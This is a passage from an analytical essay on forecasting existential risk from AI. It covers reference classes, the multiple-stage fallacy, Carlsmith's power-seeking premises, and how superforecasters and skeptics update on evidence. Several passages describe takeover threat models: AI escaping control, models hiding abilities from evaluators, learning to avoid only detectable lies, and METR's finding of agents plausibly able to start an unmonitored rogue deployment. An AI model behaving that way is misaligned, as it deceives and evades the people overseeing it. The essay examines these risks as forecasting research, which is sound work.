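Individual technologies have sometimes advanced more abruptly. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than 100 years' worth of progress on some measure, based on the earlier trend. Another five each brought between ten and 100 years' worth. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain such jumps, so these numbers don't show how common jumps are among all technologies. AI Impacts (2015, updated 2021), the project behind the study,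 treats the result as a loose upper bound.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* finds "big" discontinuities in 12 of a broader set of 50 technologies. The author estimates that about four of the 50 (8%) would meet the AI Impacts study's stricter standard, and suspects that even this is too high. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough for a forecaster to ignore over several decades and many technologies.

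A jump in one measure need not change society much. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship, but it failed as a passenger liner and was more useful for laying telegraph cables across the Atlantic. Nuclear weapons, however, had immediate consequences. For their weight, the first atomic bombs used in war released more than 1,000 times as much energy as the best chemical explosives. Physicists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in August 1945, less than seven years later. A determined government did this without waiting for consumers or companies to adopt the technology.

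AI has recently improved abruptly, while its adoption has been slower. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that models can complete. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80% reliability took an expert about an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the figure rose to three hours and six minutes.

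That survey was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, they expected it around 2047. The definition required AI to outperform highly skilled professionals at most of the non-physical work in every field, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

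On average, the superforecasters also gave a 34% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, a 23% chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 8.5% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. The last two add up to almost a one-in-three chance that AI would matter more than electricity within 14 years. This is hard to reconcile with a strong belief in slow diffusion, or with the 2% chance that skeptics gave in 2023 to explosive growth by 2070. But the two surveys involved different groups and questions, and a technology can have a huge impact without making the economy grow by 15% a year.

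### Would institutions respond in time?

Slow institutions support the slow-change prior on technology adoption, but they weaken the assumption that governments will respond quickly to danger. An agency that needs decades to replace its computers will probably also be slow to regulate a new danger. A forecaster who cites air traffic control as evidence of slow adoption therefore needs separate evidence that governments act quickly when a technology threatens people.

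Recent AI laws give mixed evidence on whether institutions change slowly. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that make such models. California moved faster, as its governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025 that required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governments have responded before any AI catastrophe, which supports the skeptics. But the European process took more than five years, and it is not yet clear that either law would stop a dangerous system.

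The skeptics did not expect drastic action soon. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median skeptic gave only a 3% chance of an enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months by 2030. A pause would have lowered their median estimate of existential catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.09%. James expected protection to come from "very good but not perfect guardrails", which he thought AI experts undervalued. Imperfect guardrails can work well against repeated small failures, because people can fix each weakness as it appears, but they offer less protection if the first serious failure leaves no chance to fix anything.

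The skeptics also expected safeguards to prevent serious harm early on. They gave a 0.2% chance that AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. If that happened, their median estimate of existential catastrophe would rise to 1.3%. Evidence could therefore weaken their confidence in a timely response, but this particular evidence would come only after many people had died.

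In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately for safety, saying that people can keep AI under control without first making sure it has the right goals, and that this does not even seem particularly hard. They acknowledge that someone could accept their economic argument about adoption and reject this one. A superforecaster who relies on their work for a low estimate of extinction risk needs the argument about control more than the one about adoption.

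Much depends on how long people would have between the first clear sign of danger and a catastrophe. Teshi, a concerned participant, expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and soon lead to far more capable systems. Institutions that needed five years to respond might then have only months. Stella, also in the concerned group, gave the best reason to expect more time. If AI improves steadily, the most advanced system will be only slightly ahead of many others, and some of those may have an interest in keeping the existing order. If one system suddenly pulled far ahead, that protection would be gone and people would have less time to react.

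## Which past cases should advanced AI be compared with?

People who expect AI to improve steadily, leaving time to react, are usually comparing it with earlier technologies. Those who compare it with the arrival of humans among the other animals expect something much worse. Both comparisons use real events, and a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on which one they choose.

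### One event, many base rates

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. If 60% of all 50-year-olds live that long, but only 35% of those who smoke and 80% of those who run marathons, the insurer has three different base rates for her. Smokers who run marathons would be a closer match, but there may be only a handful of them. Each further detail, such as her job or her parents' health, makes the group smaller, until it contains only her and there are no past outcomes to count.

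The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But the insurer may have good statistics on both smokers and marathon runners, and neither group contains the other. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every major account of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. He answers that probabilities are always conditional on something, so "35% given that she smokes" and "80% given that she runs marathons" can both be true. The insurer still has to choose which one to use to set a price.

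An insurer with a million customers can try many ways of grouping them and keep whichever predicts deaths best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class in this way when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Forecasters of human extinction have only one case, and nobody can score their choice of reference class before the outcome is known.

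### Four candidate classes

Participants in the debate have mostly compared advanced AI with four classes of past cases. The table gives rough rates for each class, with three versions of the last. The counts of technologies and predictions are round numbers for illustration, and Laplace's rule converts them into a chance for the next case. The figures for animals are approximate.

| Reference class | Outcome | Rate |
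|---|---|---|
| Technologies that might have killed everyone | None of ten did | 8% |
| Predictions of the end of the world | All 1,000 failed | 0.1% |
| Theoretical arguments with many steps | No count | None |
| All mammal species, since modern humans spread | A few hundred died out | About 6% |
| Large mammals of Australia and the Americas, after humans arrived | Most genera died out | Over 70% |
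| Other human species | All died out | 100% |

AI resembles earlier technologies in that companies design it, sell it and fix its faults. But Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, isn't trying to spread, while an AI that makes plans and pursues objectives could work against the people trying to stop it. The record of past inventions is therefore better evidence about accidents with AI than about a conflict with it.

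Failed predictions of doom are only loosely comparable to warnings about advanced AI, because many earlier prophets relied on scripture, and their failures are weak evidence against an argument based on engineering. Scientists' warnings about particular technologies are a closer match, but it is hard to count how many were right. For example, chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase them out. Because the worst never happened, a careless count would list the warning as a failure.

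The third class is any argument that reaches its conclusion through many untested steps. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Stella, a concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, as listing this among the skeptics' best points. She said that arguments for existential risk from AI often run through several steps without direct evidence, using vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that arguments of this type are often wrong. Blake, a skeptic, thought reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics. Neither counted how often such arguments have failed, and there are examples of both failure and success. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, which did not happen. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, long before anyone could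 confirm that people were warming the planet.

The fact that such arguments are often wrong also does not justify a very small probability of extinction. Suppose only one in 20 is sound, and that the argument about AI, if sound, implies a 20% chance of extinction. That alone gives a 1% chance, more than twice the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI.

The fourth class, the arrival of a more capable species, gives the highest extinction rates, but they depend heavily on which animals are included. Large animals did worst, especially where they had not evolved alongside people, although changes in climate probably contributed. Africa, where the two had evolved together, lost only about a fifth of its large mammal genera. Rats and mice have done very well. Humans are numerous, widespread and adaptable, which makes them more like rats than mammoths. But they also use huge amounts of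 land and energy, so an ambitious AI would have more reason to compete with them than people have to compete with mice.

Carlsmith considers this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Human power depends on culture and technology as well as individual intelligence, and a single person without any education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI, though that may or may not be enough.

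Many of the extinctions in this class came centuries or millennia after people arrived, but forecasts for 2100 cover only decades. The rates also apply only after such an arrival, so a forecaster must first estimate how likely advanced AI is to arrive.

### How a small weight can dominate

A forecaster who cannot choose between classes can give each one a weight. Suppose someone is 95% confident that humanity's survival record is the right guide and gives the other 5% to the arrival of a more capable species. The survival record implies a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2100. For the other class, they settle on a 20% chance after allowing for the range of rates above.

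1. The survival record contributes 95% of 0.04%, or 0.038%.
2. The more capable species contributes 5% of 20%, or 1%.
3. The total is 1.04%.

The class with only 5% of the weight supplies about 96% of the risk. If new evidence lowered the survival-record figure from 0.04% to zero, the total would fall only to 1%. Changing the weight makes far more difference:

| Weight on the more capable species | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
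|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 5% | 1.04% |
| 15% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 10% |

On these assumptions, a weight of 1.7%, or about a 1-in-60 chance that AI belongs in the alarming class, would produce the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI. A weight of about 15%, or roughly a 1-in-7 chance, would produce the experts' 3%. These weights illustrate what each group would have to believe, but the published reasons do not show anyone calculating this way.

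Under probability theory, a forecaster who is unsure which of two descriptions of the world is true must take the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities they imply. Researchers who combine forecasts from many people often use a geometric mean, which averages on a scale of ratios. With the same weights, it would give only 0.055%. Someone who starts from a tiny probability and raises it by a small ratio to allow for being wrong could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

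To choose the weight, a forecaster has to judge whether AI will have as much power over people by 2100 as people have over other animals. That judgment requires a causal account of AI, so the weight can't come from a base rate. The skeptics' median date of 2450 for that shift would justify a low weight for this century, but someone who shared the concerned group's date of 2045 could hardly choose a weight of 2%.

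### The argument over outside views

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about whether an outside view of advanced AI is possible. In the mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said it was not, because an outside view needs nearly interchangeable cases, like the other curriculum teams in Kahneman's story, and no past situation was similar enough to advanced AI. He considered looser comparisons to be analogies, which people tend to choose after deciding what answer they want.

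Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict standard. He suggested collecting past cases in which someone predicted an event and said nothing else was like it. Researchers could then count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Even with no other information, this would give a useful estimate.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this count would show when he proposed it. No existing source listed the cases, so researchers would have to decide which predictions qualified, and people with different theories would remember different examples. Yudkowsky asked why researchers should not instead use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N.

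This is a strong objection to treating the result as a neutral fact, but it doesn't make the count worthless. Researchers could agree on the rules before looking for cases, and have people who didn't know the study's purpose apply them. They would still have to choose between this class and others.

Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls the resulting contest "reference class tennis". One contributor to the forum LessWrong had compared belief in an AI-driven transformation with all past beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put their success rate at 0%. Hanson instead compared it with the few occasions when growth had moved to a much faster pace:

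| Period | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | 34 million years |
| Human hunters (population) | 230,000 years |
| Farmers (population) | 860 years |
| Industry today (economy) | About 15 years |

Each of the three past transitions shortened the doubling time by a factor of between 57 and 270. Another change of that size would cut today's 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson extrapolated to one to two weeks. Either would be a far greater break than the skeptics expected, so the outside view does not automatically favour the status quo. But this class contains only three transitions and provides no direct evidence about extinction.

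Yudkowsky offered a third class, consisting of the origin of life and the moment when human design began to work alongside evolution. He said those cases suggest that anyone expecting things to continue much as before would end up "looking pathetically overconservative". But he did not want to rely on this class either, preferring to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions would be weak and vague.

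Yudkowsky used homework to show when base rates work. A student who plans to finish eight days before the deadline, but who finished the last three assignments only a day or two before it, will probably finish this one just as late. The new assignment resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble one another, and the same forces are probably at work each time. Nothing comparable connects farming to a machine that improves its own design. In an earlier essay, *The Outside View's Domain*, he mocked looser comparisons with an argument from Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates argues that because waking and sleep come from each other, the living must come from the dead, so souls must exist in the underworld.

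In the comments on the 2010 essay, Hanson said it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had responded to Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He also described outside and inside views as ends of a continuum, running from fairly visible features of past cases to more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He suggested checking how well other people had forecast with such concepts, including "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky thought both sides should list the past events without their labels and ask how much they could learn about AI from those events alone.

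These proposals are compatible, and using both is better than arguing over which reference class to use. Hanson's test would show when a theory has a poor record, and Yudkowsky's would show when a comparison depends on a shared name, but neither gives a probability of extinction.

### What people mean by "outside view"

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks people to stop using the term "outside view" because its meaning has become too broad. He had once recommended using the outside view much more. The term originally referred only to reference classes, but he had heard people apply it to extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model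 of when AI would arrive appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

The practical danger is that people trust weaker methods because base rates have a good reputation. Studies of forecasting support using frequencies from many similar cases, but they don't show that someone should halve an estimate because it sounds strange. Kokotajlo thinks every method on his lists has its uses, including distrust of strange ideas, but he wants people to name the one they are using.

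By this standard, most of the superforecasters' stated reasons are not outside views in the original sense, and the concerned group's comparison with extinct species is also mainly an analogy. Kokotajlo gives a sample sentence about someone torn between seeing AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species, and he classifies it as analogy.

*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) is less cautious, arguing that AI is already changing the world so much that ordinary base rates may no longer apply. That may be true of the value of a career plan, the essay's main subject, but a model that can prove a theorem could still closely resemble earlier technologies in the ways that matter for extinction.

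### Why not rely on causal stories instead?

Defenders of base rates reply, with good reason, that anyone can invent a story about the future, and that a detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension would follow. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension from any cause.

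Detailed plans can also mislead people about their own lives. Yudkowsky's 2010 essay describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who had described exactly where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished an average of three days before Christmas.

Some of the concerned participants accepted this criticism. Pascal wrote that a story showing how a catastrophe could happen was a poor basis for estimating its probability. Base rates give forecasters a check on such stories, because the past cases stay the same however persuasive the story is.

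But base rates constrain a forecast only if the forecaster cannot freely change the reference class. Otherwise, they can get a low estimate by choosing failed prophecies or a high one by choosing extinct species such as mammoths. A stricter approach is to write down several plausible classes and their weights before calculating anything, then explain what AI would have to be like for each class to apply. This limits the use of invented stories but leaves room for causal reasoning where base rates offer no further guidance. Forecasters should apply the same test to stories about people noticing the danger in time as to stories about disaster.

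### Two ways to multiply

Because they distrusted long stories, many of the skeptics saw extinction as a chain of unlikely events. Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of the 11 skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the concerned group. Flint thought each step would need "some of the worst possible outcomes". This is the "default-success" outlook that Teshi described, whereas many of the concerned participants reasoned from "default-failure".

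Suppose a forecaster knows very little and gives every step a 50% chance. For extinction, the list might be:

- someone builds an AI far more capable than people;
- it acquires dangerous goals;
- it escapes human control;
- it kills everyone.

Multiplying four steps at 50% gives a 6% chance of extinction. Now the same forecaster lists what survival requires:

- developers learn how to give AI safe goals;
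- every leading developer uses the method;
- it keeps working as AI improves;
- nobody deliberately uses AI to kill everyone.

This gives a 6% chance of survival, or a 94% chance of extinction. The forecaster is equally unsure about every step on both lists, but the two answers differ by a factor of 15.

The first calculation includes only one route to extinction, and there are probably others. Three more independent routes with a 3% chance each would raise the total from 6% to 14%. The second calculation treats every safeguard as essential, though people might survive without one of them. If developers failed to give an AI safe goals, for example, somebody might still switch it off.

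The steps also affect one another. An AI with dangerous goals has more reason to escape control, and one that has escaped is better placed to kill people. If the first step has a 50% chance, and each later step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of extinction is 26%. The requirements for survival are also linked, since a world careful enough to meet the first is more likely to meet the others. With the same probabilities, the chance of survival is 26%, and the risk of extinction falls from 94% to 74%. The two estimates of extinction risk are closer but still far apart, because the forecaster has not yet compared the lists and decided which paths are missing.

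Yudkowsky calls the mistake that lowers the first estimate the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump had passed the first four stages by late March 2016. On Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Passing the early stages was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Silver may still have been right to give him a low chance at the start.

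In a passage quoted by *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says that anyone estimating the probability of a later stage must assume that every earlier stage happened. People may also avoid giving a step a probability of 95% or 99% even when that is warranted. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, whereas ten at 98% give 82%.

People make the opposite mistake too. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses people's tendency not to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. A burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks will open all ten only 35% of the time, which is lower than many people would guess. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to a risk can inflate estimates of it. If someone names 20 independent routes to extinction and gives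 each a modest-looking 2%, the total is 33%. If the right figure for each was 0.1%, the total should have been 2%.

The number of steps in an argument is not, by itself, evidence of how likely its conclusion is. A forecaster can split a step with a 40% chance into two steps with a 63% chance each, and the combined chance stays about the same. If they give each of the two steps 50% instead, the combined chance falls to 25%. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought the case for extinction was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, and they don't know how to control what it would want. A skeptic could divide that argument into ten steps without making its conclusion any less likely.

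### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how much the individual steps matter. Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve extinction.

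Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the same premises. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), gives the results:

| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
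|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that looks attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
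| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% versus 21%), but gave the last three a much lower one (0.5% versus 25%). Their overall estimate was therefore low because they thought powerful, hard-to-control AI would probably do limited damage, and that even a trillion-dollar disaster would rarely end in the loss of human control, rather than because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive or be hard to make safe.

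The superforecasters and Carlsmith differ most on disempowerment. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 40% for that premise and kept their own figures for the rest, their product would be eight times as high, at about 1.7%. Carlsmith's report contains arguments on both sides. Among those against disempowerment, an AI seeking power would need money, computers and human help, and might have to hide a lot of activity. Its opponents could also use AI, and other power-seeking systems might compete with it. After an earlier disaster, people would also be watching for another.

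But Carlsmith doubts that such warnings would be enough. Developers might fix the behaviour they had seen without changing the goals behind it. If they penalised an AI for lying, for example, it might learn to avoid only the lies they could detect. More capable systems would be better at predicting what people would catch, so warnings could become rarer while the danger remained. Some developers might also ignore the warnings for profit or advantage. These arguments make 5% look low to anyone who accepts the earlier premises, but they do not establish 40%. They explain why people might fail to stop a dangerous AI without showing how often it would win.

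The last premise is partly a moral judgment. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, perhaps because people might live well under AI control. Carlsmith considers this more a question of philosophy than of forecasting. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. They may have underestimated the probability of some premises, as the multiple-stage fallacy would predict. But the median for each premise can come from a different person, so the medians need not multiply to the median overall estimate. Some superforecasters may also have rounded a very small chance up to 1%. Because Carlsmith's list of premises could bias people towards low numbers,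 Good Judgment asked each superforecaster whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a different answer from estimating the total directly. Carlsmith's own estimate had already risen to more than 10% by May 2022.

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance that AGI would then cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4%, so they gave a higher estimate when the question had two steps instead of six and covered another 130 years. The gap between their 40% for AGI and their 80% for the first premise is harder to explain. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ but is not sure they differ enough to explain it.

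The superforecasters' low estimate made Carlsmith somewhat more skeptical of his own reasoning. He accepted that if a high estimate would have made him more confident, a low one should make him less so. But their written arguments had not moved him much, he doubted how far their record on short-range questions applied here, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would find AI less dangerous than he did. He also thought good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in weighing the considerations, a skill their written reasons might not reveal.

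## Do superforecasters update when the evidence about AI changes?

A low starting estimate does little lasting harm if the forecaster raises it once the evidence changes. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in the adversarial collaboration which events would change their minds, and by how much. Some of those events have since happened. Later surveys show that superforecasters now expect considerably more from AI than they did, but there is far less evidence about whether they have raised their estimates of extinction risk.

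### What the skeptics said would move them

For each possible event, participants estimated the chance that it would happen, usually by 2030, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if it did. The event most likely to bring the two camps closer together was a finding by METR, or a similar group of evaluators, that the most advanced AI models could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation when running "in the wild". The finding would have to come from tests in real-world conditions or something very close to them.

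The median skeptic gave this finding a 1% chance by the end of 2030, and said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That is a Bayes factor of about 10, which is a strong response to one piece of evidence. But the same figures imply that most catastrophes would come without this warning:

1. The chance that evaluators report the finding and a catastrophe follows is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.
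2. The chance of a catastrophe, with or without the finding, is 0.1%.
3. The finding therefore comes before 0.01/0.1, or 10%, of catastrophes.
4. The other 90% happen in worlds where evaluators have reported nothing of the kind by the end of 2030. If that date passes without the finding, the estimate falls only to 0.09%.

This can be reasonable, because the AI that causes a catastrophe in 2080 may be nothing like the models that evaluators can test in the 2020s. But a skeptic with these views should find very little reassurance in a decade without alarming evidence. If their estimate is too low, they also should not count on getting this warning in time to correct it.

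A low estimate also limits how likely a forecaster can consider a large increase in it. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, must average to their current one.

One skeptic noticed this problem in their own forecast. They had put the risk at 0.000001%, but thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would lead them to revise it, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that the estimate was already too low and multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

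The medians in the calculation above come from different people, so perhaps no skeptic held that exact combination of views. Rosenberg and colleagues give a second figure in an appendix, where the median skeptic would rise only to 0.25%. With that figure, the finding would come before only 2.5% of catastrophes. The table below avoids the problem of mixed medians by using answers from single participants. Its last two columns are calculated from the first three.

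| Participant | Estimate before | Chance of the finding | Estimate after the finding | Bayes factor | Catastrophes preceded by the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus (skeptic) | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 10 | 35% |
| Kim (skeptic) | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% | 260 | 25% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 1.1 | 17% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 1.5 | 42% |
| Ume (concerned) | 60% | 6% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.3% |

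Kim began with one of the lower estimates but would have abandoned it at once in response to the finding. She thought a self-copying AI could become a virus that nobody could find, and that a single mistake or one ill-tempered person might release it. Gus took the finding to mean that people were designing systems that would be hard to control. Blake thought the finding much more likely than Gus or Kim did, but was barely concerned by it, because evaluators might produce such behaviour by putting a model under pressure in artificial conditions.

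Ume's estimate would have fallen by a factor of 20. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to pass the tests would probably hide its abilities, so one that openly displayed them would probably be safe. The finding's effect on each of the five estimates depended on what that person already believed about AI.

Two of the 11 skeptics would not have updated at all. One skeptic, James, doubted that the finding would point to disaster. James reasoned that models might only barely meet the criteria, that the evaluators would be reporting what a system could do rather than what it was doing, and that the news would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

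Claire first put the risk at 0.0000001%, a typo they later corrected to 0.0001%, which is a thousand times higher. They said their estimate would not change even if three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. Claire seemed to have the most fixed view of all, but the question was a poor test of stubbornness because it asked about reassuring news, and someone that close to zero has almost no room to move down.

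The skeptics' changes during the eight weeks had little to do with warning signs. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of worry about the period when AI would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior. Another raised their estimate because 77 years had come to seem a long time to forecast with certainty. One cut their estimate, then doubled it after seeing that most people's were higher. Another raised theirs, then lowered it partway while working out what the study's definition of a collapse implied. If estimates this small can double for such reasons, a modest response to real evidence would be hard to detect.

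### Has the warning come?

By late 2026, evaluators had reached conclusions similar to the 2023 finding, but not clearly equivalent to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

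That conclusion does not by itself meet the terms of the question, which also requires models that can gather resources and survive attempts to switch them off. It concerns only starting a small deployment, and "plausibly" is weaker than a demonstration. But a finding by any similar project would count, and the question stays open until the end of 2030. The median skeptic's 1% looks too low for something evaluators had come this close to within three years.

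A skeptic who now thinks the finding more likely must either raise their estimate of catastrophe or decide that the finding would matter less than they once thought. Suppose they give the finding a 30% chance, and still expect to move to 1% if it comes and to 0.09% if it does not. Their present estimate of catastrophe should then be about 0.36%, more than three times the original 0.1%.

Skeptics may have good grounds for deciding that models have met the conditions only technically. Ash, a skeptic, predicted in 2023 that models might meet them "in an underwhelming way". Eve, another skeptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that models had technically met them. But the same reasoning makes it easy to discount any warning after it arrives. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks AI is safe will picture a harmless version of the event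 when answering the question, so their answer may not apply to an alarming version.

A moderator asked Blake to consider a scenario in which, by 2030, an AI asked to book a table for dinner began copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Blake called this only "somewhat useful" as a sign, because a limited scare might reduce the risk by alerting people. Blake would have updated "marginally" on proof of real physical harm, and further, though not radically, if the harm continued or grew.

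Another of the 2023 events has already happened. Participants estimated the chance that an AI would solve at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which carry rewards of $1 million each. The median estimate was 20% among skeptics and 10% among concerned participants. In September 2026, Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, which thousands of AI agents had found in 88 hours.

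By the skeptics' own account, this should hardly affect their estimates of catastrophe. Their median was 0.12% if the event happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's estimate would have been slightly lower, at 20% instead of about 24%.

Forecasters can be consistent and still update only slightly on such news. The skeptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. If the whole danger comes from such AI, learning that it will certainly arrive by then raises an estimate of 0.1% only to about 0.11%. The arrival date matters somewhat more. If powerful AI brings the same small risk of extinction every year, its arrival in 2047 instead of 2060 would mean 53 years of exposure before 2100 instead of 40. That would raise the risk by about a third, taking the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 0.5%.

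Evidence of rapid progress can therefore leave a low estimate almost unchanged if the forecaster does not think speed itself is dangerous. Many experts think it is. They argue that faster progress, besides adding years of exposure, would raise the yearly risk because governments and companies would have less time to adapt.

### How accurate were the 2022 forecasts?

The skeptics said how they expected to react to news about AI, but researchers can also score forecasts from the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2025 study of the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. (The total of 172 is higher than the 59 topics participants debated, presumably because it counts each date within a question separately.) The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

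Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat that rule.

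AI was the area where superforecasters did worst relative to experts. The table gives the probability that each group assigned in 2022 to what later happened. The first three rows are benchmarks, standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many school and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
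| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030. The experts also gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance, so they underestimated progress too, though by less.

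These results should move someone who is unsure which group understands AI progress better towards the experts, who gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave it. The four results are not independent, because rapid improvement in language models helped to cause all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if the results amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. That is still a good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, which depends on what follows from that progress.

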